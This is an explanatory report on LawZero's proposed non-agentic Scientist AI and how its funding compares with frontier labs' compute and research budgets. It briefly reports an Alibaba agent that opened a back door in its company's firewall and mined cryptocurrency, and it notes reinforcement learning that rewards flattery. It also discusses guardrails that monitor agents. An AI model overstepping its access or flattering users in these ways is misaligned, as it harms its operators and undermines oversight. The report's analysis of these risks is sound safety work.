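# Money and researchers behind Scientist AI compared with the frontier agent labs

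## What Scientist AI is and what it would compete with

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals or taking actions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio conceived it, and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where he is scientific director, is trying to build it. A Scientist AI would answer a question with a probability and the explanations behind it. The frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general models. They are mostly building agents, which plan and act over many steps to reach a goal.

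When the 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed Bengio in April 2026, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy, while the AI companies were collectively spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and training. How much of that gap a Scientist AI project would have to close depends on what the system is for.

### How labs make an agent

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that the outputs score better on some measure. Bengio and the labs disagree mostly about what that measure should be.

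Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes the labs' training as two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate human writing by predicting the next word in a large fraction of everything ever digitized, and it picks up encyclopedic knowledge on the way. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

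Labs use reinforcement learning for several purposes. On problems with checkable answers, the model learns to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In agentic training, it practices using software tools and dealing with people until it completes the tasks it is given. In alignment training, it earns reward for behavior that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of. Researchers call everything after pretraining "post-training". Capability improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on that year's International AI Safety Report. To get a working agent, developers then run the model in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result, and continues until the task is done.

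Bengio objects that both stages give the model goals that nobody chose. The people who wrote the pretraining text had goals, such as staying alive, and the model picks these up by imitating the text. Reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the score, including flattery. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls the result "implicit agency". One of its examples is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that connected to an outside address, in effect opening a back door in the company's firewall, and used company chips to mine cryptocurrency.

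That incident is good evidence that agents do things nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence about why. It can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of reward, and LawZero concedes that the best-known laboratory demonstrations had contrived elements. Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody has a guarantee that the labs' current fixes will fail, but that even a 1% chance of disaster is too high.

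### Explanations and probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of Scientist AI, a proposed alternative to AI agents. The design has two components. A world model takes in observations and proposes theories, which are cause-and-effect explanations in ordinary sentences or formal logic. An inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a given question.

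Both components follow Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Each theory T gets a weight that depends on the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second, the prior, measures simplicity: it halves with every extra bit that it takes to write the theory down, so ten extra bits cost a theory a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. To find the probability of answer Y to question X, the inference machine averages over all the theories instead of betting on the best one:

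P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summing over theories T

No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum over all of them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the frontier labs' models.

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, includes the sample question "Will this drug effectively treat this pulmonary disease?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that early results fit two explanations. The first, with a weight of 0.6, is that the drug reduces inflammation, which would give it a 70% chance of working in a large trial. The second, with a weight of 0.4, is that the first patients had unusually mild cases, which would give it a 10% chance. A Scientist AI would give a probability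 of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46 and show both explanations. It could also estimate which experiment would best distinguish between them, and people would decide whether to run it.

An agent given the same question might search the literature, run a statistical analysis, write to the trial's investigators and, if it had a purchasing account, order a laboratory test. Many users would find that more helpful than a number. But the agent's training has also rewarded it for answers that raters like, and if its task were to get the drug approved, interpreting the early results generously would help it succeed.

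The Scientist AI design changes the data and the training objective so that the number the system gives is meant to be honest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current formal version, in which the inference machine has become the "Predictor" and an "Explainer" proposes the explanations.

The change to the data is called contextualization. A press release that reads "the drug works" enters the dataset as "the company claimed that the drug works", which is true even if the drug is useless. A much smaller set of statements, such as proven theorems, the outputs of computer programs and direct measurements, is entered as plain fact. The network learns the difference between the two forms, so users can ask questions in the factual form. The change to the objective is called consequence invariance. Training scores the Predictor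 only on how well it accounts for a fixed dataset, not on what happens after someone acts on an answer.

Scientist AI is still a design. The 2026 paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that almost everything else carries over from the labs' methods, including the network architectures and the raw text. If he is right, the labs' costs are a reasonable guide to the cost of a Scientist AI of the same size.

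### What "non-agentic" means

The 2025 paper breaks agency down into three pillars, each a matter of degree.

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has one, since it plays to win. A classifier that learns only to match its data has none, though one that counts a particular category double does.

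Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one would remove most of the risk. Scientist AI keeps intelligence and restricts the other two. Its only affordance is reporting probabilities. It should have no goal-directedness, because training never rewards an outcome in the world and the system carries no memory from one question to the next. The researchers restrict both, though restricting one might be enough, because agency comes in degrees and a single safeguard could fail. The system can still understand agents, and in *Introducing LawZero* Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

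One of the two obvious ways agency could return is through the effect of the AI's answers on the world. If voters trust an AI's election forecast enough, predicting either candidate's victory could make it happen, and the system would in effect be choosing the winner. The proposed remedy is to ask conditional questions ("if you published this forecast, what would happen?"), which have only one right answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such questions during training is an open problem.

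A user can also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. No training objective prevents this, so the developers would have to control who can use the predictor and what they can ask it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explicitly limits its formal safety argument to hidden goals arising inside the predictor, under stated assumptions. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

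### Three roles, three standards

"Closing the gap" with the frontier labs could mean quite different things, depending on which job the Scientist AI has to do.

Scientist AI's nearest-term use is as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is above a set threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. A separate layer of software compares the predicted consequences with safety limits before letting the patch through. If a safety rule is ambiguous, the guardrail considers all the plausible readings, so it can block an action that is dangerous under only some of them.

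According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, since a smarter agent could find its blind spots. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a guardrail needs less compute than a full agent because it specializes in predicting harm. But he also agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that monitoring an agent with an equally capable Scientist AI would roughly double the compute needed. These statements are compatible if specialization lets a small system match a large one at predicting harm. Nobody has shown that yet, and the compute a guardrail needs depends heavily on it. Guardrails would also have to improve with each new generation of agents.

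As a tool for scientific research, a Scientist AI would propose hypotheses and pick out informative experiments. LawZero (2025) mentions drug discovery as one application. The system would need to be useful to scientists in some field, but it wouldn't have to match the best agent at everything. The 2025 paper suggests that narrow systems may be enough for much of this work, citing AI's success at predicting how proteins fold. An old worry is that a system that can't run its own experiments will learn less than one that can. Bengio replies that it can learn from records of anyone's experiments and recommend new ones for people to perform. That seems fair for fields with plenty of shared data but less convincing elsewhere. Helping people work out whether superintelligent AI can be safe at all is a harder research task, and it probably does require a system near the frontier.

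In its most ambitious role, Scientist AI would be a full alternative that customers buy instead of agents. The 2025 paper doesn't include this role among the three uses it lists, and a system that only answers questions could hardly fill it, because customers want work done. Bengio's more recent plan is to build an agent from the predictor by asking it which actions would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, though the resulting system would no longer be strictly non-agentic.

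For this role, Scientist AI would have to match state-of-the-art systems. Bengio said this would require a network and training effort of similar scale, which LawZero could not afford by itself. He also expects the approach to be more capable for the same compute, because models that learn causes should handle unfamiliar situations better. Wiblin was skeptical because, if that were true, the labs would be investing heavily in the idea. Bengio answered that the labs hadn't yet seen the mathematics and were too absorbed in competing with one another. Only a direct comparison of models of equal size will settle this, and LawZero plans to run one.

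### Four terms for comparing budgets

*Compute* is processing power. People measure it by arithmetic operations, by the number of chips and how long they run, or by what it costs. *Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI mainly means data centers and chips. *Research compute* is the part of a lab's compute used for experiments, generating data and training, rather than for serving customers. The *final training run* is the single run that produces a released model, excluding the experiments that led up to it.

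The same chip can fall under all four. Suppose a lab buys one in January. Its full price counts toward that year's capital expenditure, even though the chip will work for years. The lab uses it for small experiments in spring and for some weeks of a final training run in summer, and both count as research compute. After that, the lab uses it to answer customers' questions, which counts as compute but not research.

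A nonprofit that rents its chips has no capital expenditure on them, however much it uses them, so dividing a lab's data-center budget by LawZero's grants compares unlike things. The comparison also depends on whether the team is building a guardrail or a full alternative. If it makes a guardrail by further training an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), it gets the results of someone else's final training run for free. But a full alternative with the formal safety guarantee has to be trained from scratch, because Bengio's mathematics doesn't cover models first trained with the labs' methods. The team would need its own frontier-sized training run, as well as the research compute to learn how to do it.

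## What Scientist AI projects have to spend

Most of the money for building a Scientist AI goes to LawZero. It has raised a little over US$35 million from philanthropists, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million more. At C$1.37 to the US dollar, that ceiling is about US$219 million. (The rate is the one implied by University of Toronto's *U of T startup Blue J Legal raises $167 million*, which gives the size of a 2025 financing in both currencies. A 5% move since then would change the total by about US$10 million.)

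### Philanthropy in 2025

LawZero launched in June 2025 with about US$30 million. Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization associated with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Two other donors were the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research then called Open Philanthropy.

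Bengio told Axios that the funding would last about 18 months, or about US$20 million a year. LawZero had 15 staff at the time, so this came to about US$1.3 million per person a year, which must have left room for a good deal of hiring and compute. On that schedule, the money would have run out around December 2026.

In August 2025 the Gates Foundation added a grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, LawZero didn't disclose the amount but said its total funding had risen from US$30 million at launch to more than US$35 million. The grant was therefore probably about US$5 million, or less if anyone else gave that summer. At LawZero's original rate of spending, that would have funded about three more months. Spending has almost certainly risen since, because the team had grown to about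 40 by July 2026.

Philanthropic funding seems to have leveled off after that, since the total Bengio reported to 80,000 Hours eight months later was about the same. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as another backer. That foundation mostly manages other donors' money, so its name doesn't reveal who decided to give.

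Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, gives a different launch figure, saying LawZero started with "$40 million from philanthropic backers" without naming the currency. This is almost certainly the same money in Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was about C$41 million and Canadian publications often write Canadian dollars with a plain dollar sign. In a June report on LawZero's new co-president, Sam Ramadori, Hemmadi (2025) called the sum an "initial endowment of US$30 million". The word "endowment" is a little misleading, because universities invest their endowments and spend the returns, whereas LawZero planned to spend the whole amount within a year and a half.

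### How Canada and Germany came to pay

Canada and Germany first mentioned LawZero together in February 2026, when they signed a joint declaration on AI and started a "Sovereign Technology Alliance". The alliance is meant to build AI capacity that the two governments control and to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the declaration identified LawZero's work as a potential area for future cooperation, but it promised no money.

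That same month Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. A letter of intent records that both sides expect to make a deal, usually without binding either to a price. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that LawZero couldn't yet say how much it wanted, from Ottawa or in total. It was starting a fundraising campaign that would let it grow past 200 staff. The Globe and Mail reported that more than $100 million, presumably Canadian, was under discussion.

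In June, Canada's national AI strategy cited LawZero and Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses, as examples of Canadian makers of foundation models. These are the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The strategy proposed treating such models as "strategic assets", The Logic reported. In July, Ramadori told Patriquin that LawZero was seeking federal money partly to pay for growth and compute.

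The announcement came on September 16, 2026, at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. Germany is to pay half, or about €100 million, according to *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an AFP story carried by Unternehmen-Heute. Canada is to pay the other half, C$150 million. Each half is worth about US$110 million.

The next day, the German version of LawZero's press release put the total at 300 million *US* dollars, which is about US$81 million too high. This must be a mistake, because €100 million is half the total and would equal US$150 million only if a euro bought US$1.50.

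### A ceiling with conditions

LawZero's English release describes the commitment as "up to" C$300 million. Some news reports left out "up to". For example, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) says that LawZero has "secured" the money.

In government funding, "up to" normally sets a maximum. The recipient signs an agreement listing the costs the government will cover, then receives the money in installments, often after showing that it has spent the last one as agreed or reached a milestone. If the project turns out smaller or slower than planned, the government pays less. Ottawa used the same wording for Cohere. According to *Canadian sovereign AI*, an online overview of Canada's public computing plans, the government committed up to C$240 million (US$175 million) toward a "multibillion-dollar" data center that Cohere would build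 with the American cloud company CoreWeave. LawZero has announced no private partner on that scale.

How fast LawZero can spend depends on how many years the C$300 million has to last, and that doesn't appear to be public. Neither Riehl nor AFP gives a number of years or a payment schedule. Three and five years seem like reasonable guesses for a research commitment of this size:

| Money paid out | Over three years | Over five years |
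|---|---|---|
| The full C$300 million | US$73 million a year | US$44 million a year |
| Half of it | US$37 million a year | US$22 million a year |

If all the money arrives, LawZero's annual budget will be two to four times the US$20 million it planned at launch. If only half arrives and has to last five years, LawZero will spend at about its 2025 rate, with a much larger team to pay.

LawZero had tens of millions of dollars in 2025. Philanthropy and the government commitment now bring the total it has been promised to about US$254 million. The amount it can spend in a year is probably still in the tens of millions, and this is the figure to compare with a frontier lab's annual budget.

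The money also comes with conditions on where it is spent. Germany's digital ministry said its share would support research and development at LawZero's new Berlin office. On the Canadian side, Riehl reported that LawZero will set up dedicated computing infrastructure through a partnership with Hypertec and 5C, two Canadian data center companies. LawZero says it needs this compute to do its research at scale.

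If Germany's half is spent in Berlin, Canada's half has to pay for the Canadian compute and the growth of the Montréal team. The second row of the table then describes the Canadian operation even if both governments pay in full. Its budget would be US$22 million to US$37 million a year, and every extra researcher in Montréal would leave less of that for chips. The split may be less strict in practice, because Berlin researchers will also need compute and the German money might pay for some of it, perhaps even on machines in Canada. The public descriptions don't make this clear.

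They also don't say how much of the commitment is cash and how much is compute. A government can give a research group money to rent chips or time on machines it has already paid for. Cash is more flexible, because LawZero could spend it on salaries in a year when its methods weren't ready for a large training run. Compute can be worth more or less than its stated value, depending on whether the chips are recent and available when the researchers need them. A requirement that the machines be Canadian also makes it harder for LawZero to find the cheapest supplier, although a dedicated cluster could make up for that by sparing researchers the wait for chips.

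Mila, the Quebec AI institute that incubated LawZero and still houses it, is working with 5C and Hypertec on a $250 million campus and research hub. If that sum is in Canadian dollars, it is about US$182 million. The campus is a separate project, so its cost is not part of LawZero's budget, but it helps explain how the two companies became LawZero's partners.

Ramadori told Patriquin that LawZero could eventually employ well over 300 people. Split among 300 people, US$44 million a year is less than US$150,000 each, with nothing left for chips. Either LawZero expects to raise much more or the larger team is a long way off.

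### Donated chips and future sales

In July 2026 LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. LawZero said the resources were for training and evaluating "core components" of the Scientist AI at scale. It did not say how many chips the donation covered, how long it would last or what it was worth.

The missing numbers matter because the donation could be trivial or very large. At an assumed rental price of US$3 an hour per advanced chip, a thousand chips running for a year would be worth about US$26 million, more than LawZero's whole planned budget for its first year. Fifty chips would be worth US$1.3 million. "Core components" suggests experiments on parts of the system rather than a full-sized training run, but such experiments could use either number of chips. The only safe treatment is to leave the donation out of the total, which is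 therefore a bit low.

LawZero is a nonprofit, but it intends to develop products to sell, which could eventually bring in money too. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the immediate goal is a guardrail that could attach to existing models. She also imagines working with companies such as Cohere to build LawZero's methods into their systems, and "maybe at the end" a new model that competes with ChatGPT and Claude. Starting with a guardrail suits LawZero's budget better than starting with a new model.

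Patriquin cites a forecast by the market research firm Precedence Research that worldwide sales of AI trust, risk and security products will reach US$21 billion by 2035. Such forecasts are weak evidence even about the whole market, and this one is almost no help in estimating LawZero's share. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so sales are unlikely to pay for much of the research before then. Ramadori doesn't seem to be counting on sales, and said the staff would be "opening champagne bottles" if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

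### Dependence on two governments

LawZero has said it is a nonprofit so that neither the market nor governments can pressure it to compromise on safety. If the full commitment arrives, Canada and Germany will have supplied about 86% of the money it has raised.

The governments want some things that LawZero's founders didn't set out to provide. Canada's strategy says that foundation models should be able to grow globally "while remaining anchored on Canadian soil". LawZero describes safe AI as a global public good. These aims could conflict if, for example, the best use of a new training method were to give it to an American lab, or if the cheapest large cluster were in Texas.

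So far the conflict is mostly hypothetical. Solomon has described LawZero's system as oversight for agents that frontier labs deploy "worldwide", which is also what LawZero wants. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the project an alternative to potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents, which is close to Bengio's case for it. With two government funders, each also has less leverage than a single one would. The more ordinary risk is that a change of budget or government in either country could disrupt a commitment lasting several years. A delay in either country would be awkward for an organization that has hired people in expectation of the money.

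### Other projects that might count

Safeguarded AI is the program most similar to Scientist AI that has a substantial budget. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research. ARIA set aside £59 million for it (roughly US$75–80 million). Bengio became the program's scientific director in 2024, before LawZero existed.

Safeguarded AI's original plan has a "gatekeeper" that checks what another AI proposes to do, much like LawZero's guardrail. Experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI then proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the grid will stay within the specification. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof and rejects it if it is wrong, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

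However, a Scientist AI would learn a general world model from data, while Safeguarded AI relies on models of particular domains that people can inspect, and its guarantees are only as good as those models. Much of its budget was meant for mathematical tools and trials in specific industries. Its results could help LawZero, for example with writing safety rules precisely enough for a guardrail to apply, but the money doesn't pay for training a large general predictor. Its funding is therefore better counted as support for a related approach than as part of the Scientist AI budget.

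Many other projects use the term "world model" but aren't candidates. Companies build world models of physical scenes so that robots can plan their movements, and in those systems the model is part of an agent. Public money for new AI labs doesn't automatically count either. Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation is running a €125 million competition whose ten finalists are to build labs that can compete with those of the US and China (SPRIND, 2026). A contestant could choose a non-agentic design, but the competition's stated goal doesn't require one.

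Even a generous count therefore changes the comparison very little. Safeguarded AI's full budget plus everything LawZero has raised or been promised comes to about US$330 million, spread over several years and two research programs.

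## What frontier labs spend, and which comparison is fair

Five American technology companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets (dollars are American unless marked C$). That is about 3,800 times the up to $219 million that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, but the comparison is poor. It overstates the funding gap between frontier labs and LawZero because much of the $828 billion will buy things no frontier lab will use. It also understates the gap because it compares one year of the companies' spending with a commitment that will probably have to last three to five years.

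### What the $828 billion buys

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the companies' own spending forecasts, using the top of every range. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet as much as $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta as much as $145 billion. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, could spend $88 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the first four companies at $720 billion to $740 billion and thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

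Some of this spending isn't for AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, AWS. About a third went elsewhere, and AWS also rents out plenty of ordinary computing. SpaceX presumably spends part of its budget on rockets and satellites. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), some of the money also pays for future capacity, such as data center leases and power contracts, or for maintaining existing systems.

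Chips and buildings also last for years. Alphabet said about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest to data centers, which last seven to 40. If all five companies split their spending the same way, and the buildings lasted 20 years, the assets they buy in 2026 would cost them about $104 billion a year. A project that rents its chips pays this kind of yearly cost, plus electricity and the owner's profit, so the yearly cost is a better match for LawZero's spending than the purchase price.

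Capital expenditure can also make a lab look much smaller than it is. Anthropic is one of the world's biggest users of AI chips, but *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 at only $482 million, about twice LawZero's government commitment. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public.) The figure is low because Anthropic rents nearly all its computing from Amazon, Google and others, whose capital expenditure already includes the chips. Adding Anthropic's compute bill to the $828 billion would count the same hardware twice.

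### The labs' share of the world's chips

The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, open-weight models and the recommender systems that choose which ads and videos people see. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes compute for companies using Google's Gemini models. By outside estimates, Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025.

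Epoch counts in H100-equivalents. One unit is the arithmetic speed, on paper, of an H100, an Nvidia chip that became the industry's usual yardstick. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Lab | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
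| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million units, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch thinks were running worldwide. Applying that share to the $828 billion leaves about $320 billion for the five labs and cuts the ratio from 3,800 to about 1,500. This estimate is crude because the 38% covers chips already running in 2025, while the $828 billion is for chips that will run later, when the labs' share will probably be larger.

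If LawZero receives the full commitment over three years, spends half of each year's money on compute and pays $3 an hour for each H100, it could run about 1,400 of them all year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1,250 times that many.

Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is the most solid, because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch takes the power added each year, assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling at about that time, and divides by the power each type of chip needs. As a check, it makes a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the hourly price of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that the two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million,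 but differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

The Anthropic estimate is less reliable. It depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on its main rival. That capacity would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch also mentions differences in accounting. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide mostly because it is unclear how much of the parent company's hardware the lab gets to use.

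### One lab's compute bill

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. It spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and $6.8 billion in 2024, so each year's bill has been two and a half to three times the previous year's.

Anthropic's bill has grown faster than OpenAI's, from a lower base. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to about $6.8 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which takes the figure from the S-1. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, and puts Anthropic's growth at four times a year and OpenAI's at three.

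At that rate, Anthropic spends about $109 million a day on compute. LawZero's whole government commitment would cover about two days.

Part of the third-quarter jump came from higher prices. According to the amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Since $5 billion of the bill was short-term, the number of chips Anthropic used must have grown more slowly than its spending. The two labs' bills aren't strictly comparable either. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models inside Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud products, while Microsoft has paid for the chips that run OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's cloud products. Epoch thinks this affects its compute estimates by perhaps 10% to 25%.

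A large part of each lab's compute bill goes to serving customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, based on December 2025 figures that were partly projections. A research nonprofit without customers has no inference bill on this scale, so comparing its budget with a lab's whole compute bill still overstates the research gap.

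### Research budgets

A lab's research budget is the closest match to LawZero's total spending, because LawZero spends nearly all its money on research. That budget covers researchers' pay and compute, but not advertising or the cost of answering customers' questions.

OpenAI's research and development (R&D) spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's report on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. The 2025 figure is about 88 times all the government funding committed to LawZero. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, a similar rate to OpenAI's in 2025. R&D World compared Anthropic's R&D budget to that of the drug company Eli Lilly.

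The 88 to 1 ratio still compares one year with several. If LawZero gets the full commitment over three years, OpenAI's 2025 research budget was about 260 times LawZero's yearly budget. Over five years, the ratio is about 440 to 1. These two ratios are the fairest measure of the funding gap between a Scientist AI project and a frontier lab, although the OpenAI figure is a year out of date. If OpenAI's research spending grew as fast in 2026 as in 2025, it would reach about $47 billion, which seems believable given the company's total costs. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so its operating costs were about $21 billion in that quarter alone.

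Anthropic's reported losses are a much worse guide to its spending. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The charge reflects a rise in the value of notes Anthropic had issued that convert into shares, not money spent on chips or staff. The operating loss was $693 million.

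OpenAI probably spent between $8 billion and $11 billion of its research budget on compute, which would leave at least $8 billion for people, data and everything else. The low figure assumes that about half of the $16.3 billion compute bill was for research. The high figure is based on the leaked accounts, which show $10.6 billion of research spending going to Microsoft, then OpenAI's main cloud supplier, presumably mostly for compute.

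### The final training run

Only a small part of research compute goes into final training runs. Epoch AI estimated this share for OpenAI in 2024, starting from investor documents that journalists had seen. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion on research and training. It then estimated the cost of training each model that OpenAI released or announced between about spring 2024 and spring 2025.

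The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch's low and high estimates were 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of each range (using geometric means) is about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12:

63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations instead. GPT-4o, for example, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, these models together add about $60 million at the middle estimates. That brings the total to about $450 million, or 9% of the $5 billion. With every input at Epoch's high estimate, the final runs would cost about $1.7 billion, or a third of the $5 billion.

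Epoch's finding that most of the research compute went to experiments holds up well, even though the inputs are rough. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch also counted only models that OpenAI released or announced, so it would count a large failed run as research. Epoch sees the same pattern at other labs.

GPT-4.5's final run cost less than twice LawZero's government commitment, but that comparison understates the current gap because the labs' compute spending has multiplied since. If OpenAI again spends half its compute budget on research in 2026, and a tenth of that research compute on final runs, those runs will cost about $2.5 billion. A lab that could pay for only the final run would also have to get the design right the first time. OpenAI spent roughly ten times as much on experiments to decide what to put in its final runs, and nobody has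 yet done such experiments for the new parts of a Scientist AI.

### The gap at each step

The table compares each kind of spending with LawZero's full C$300 million and with one year's share of it, if the governments pay the whole amount over three or five years.

| Frontier spending | Amount | Ratio to the whole ($219 million) | Ratio to one year of three ($73 million) | Ratio to one year of five ($44 million) |
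|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies' capital expenditure, 2026 | $828 billion | 3,800 | 11,000 | 19,000 |
| Frontier labs' rough share of it | $320 billion | 1,500 | 4,400 | 7,300 |
| OpenAI's planned compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 230 | 680 | 1,100 |
| Anthropic's compute, at its third-quarter 2026 rate | $40 billion | 180 | 550 | 910 |
| Anthropic's research, at its first-half 2026 rate | $19.5 billion | 89 | 270 | 440 |
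| OpenAI's research, 2025 | $19.2 billion | 88 | 260 | 440 |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2025 | $8–11 billion | 37–48 | 110–150 | 190–240 |
| OpenAI's final runs, 2026, if earlier shares hold | $2.5 billion | 11 | 34 | 57 |
| GPT-4.5's final run | $0.39 billion | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The last two columns are the right comparison for yearly spending. The first ratio makes more sense for GPT-4.5's final run, since a project could save up for one large run. Adding the roughly $35 million that LawZero has raised from philanthropists would lower the ratios calculated from the whole sum by about a seventh.

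### How much of the spending is specific to agents

A Scientist AI doesn't need everything the labs pay for, so the gap in relevant spending is smaller than the gap in total spending. No lab seems to publish how it divides research compute between agents and other work, but we can still identify which kinds of work would also apply to a Scientist AI.

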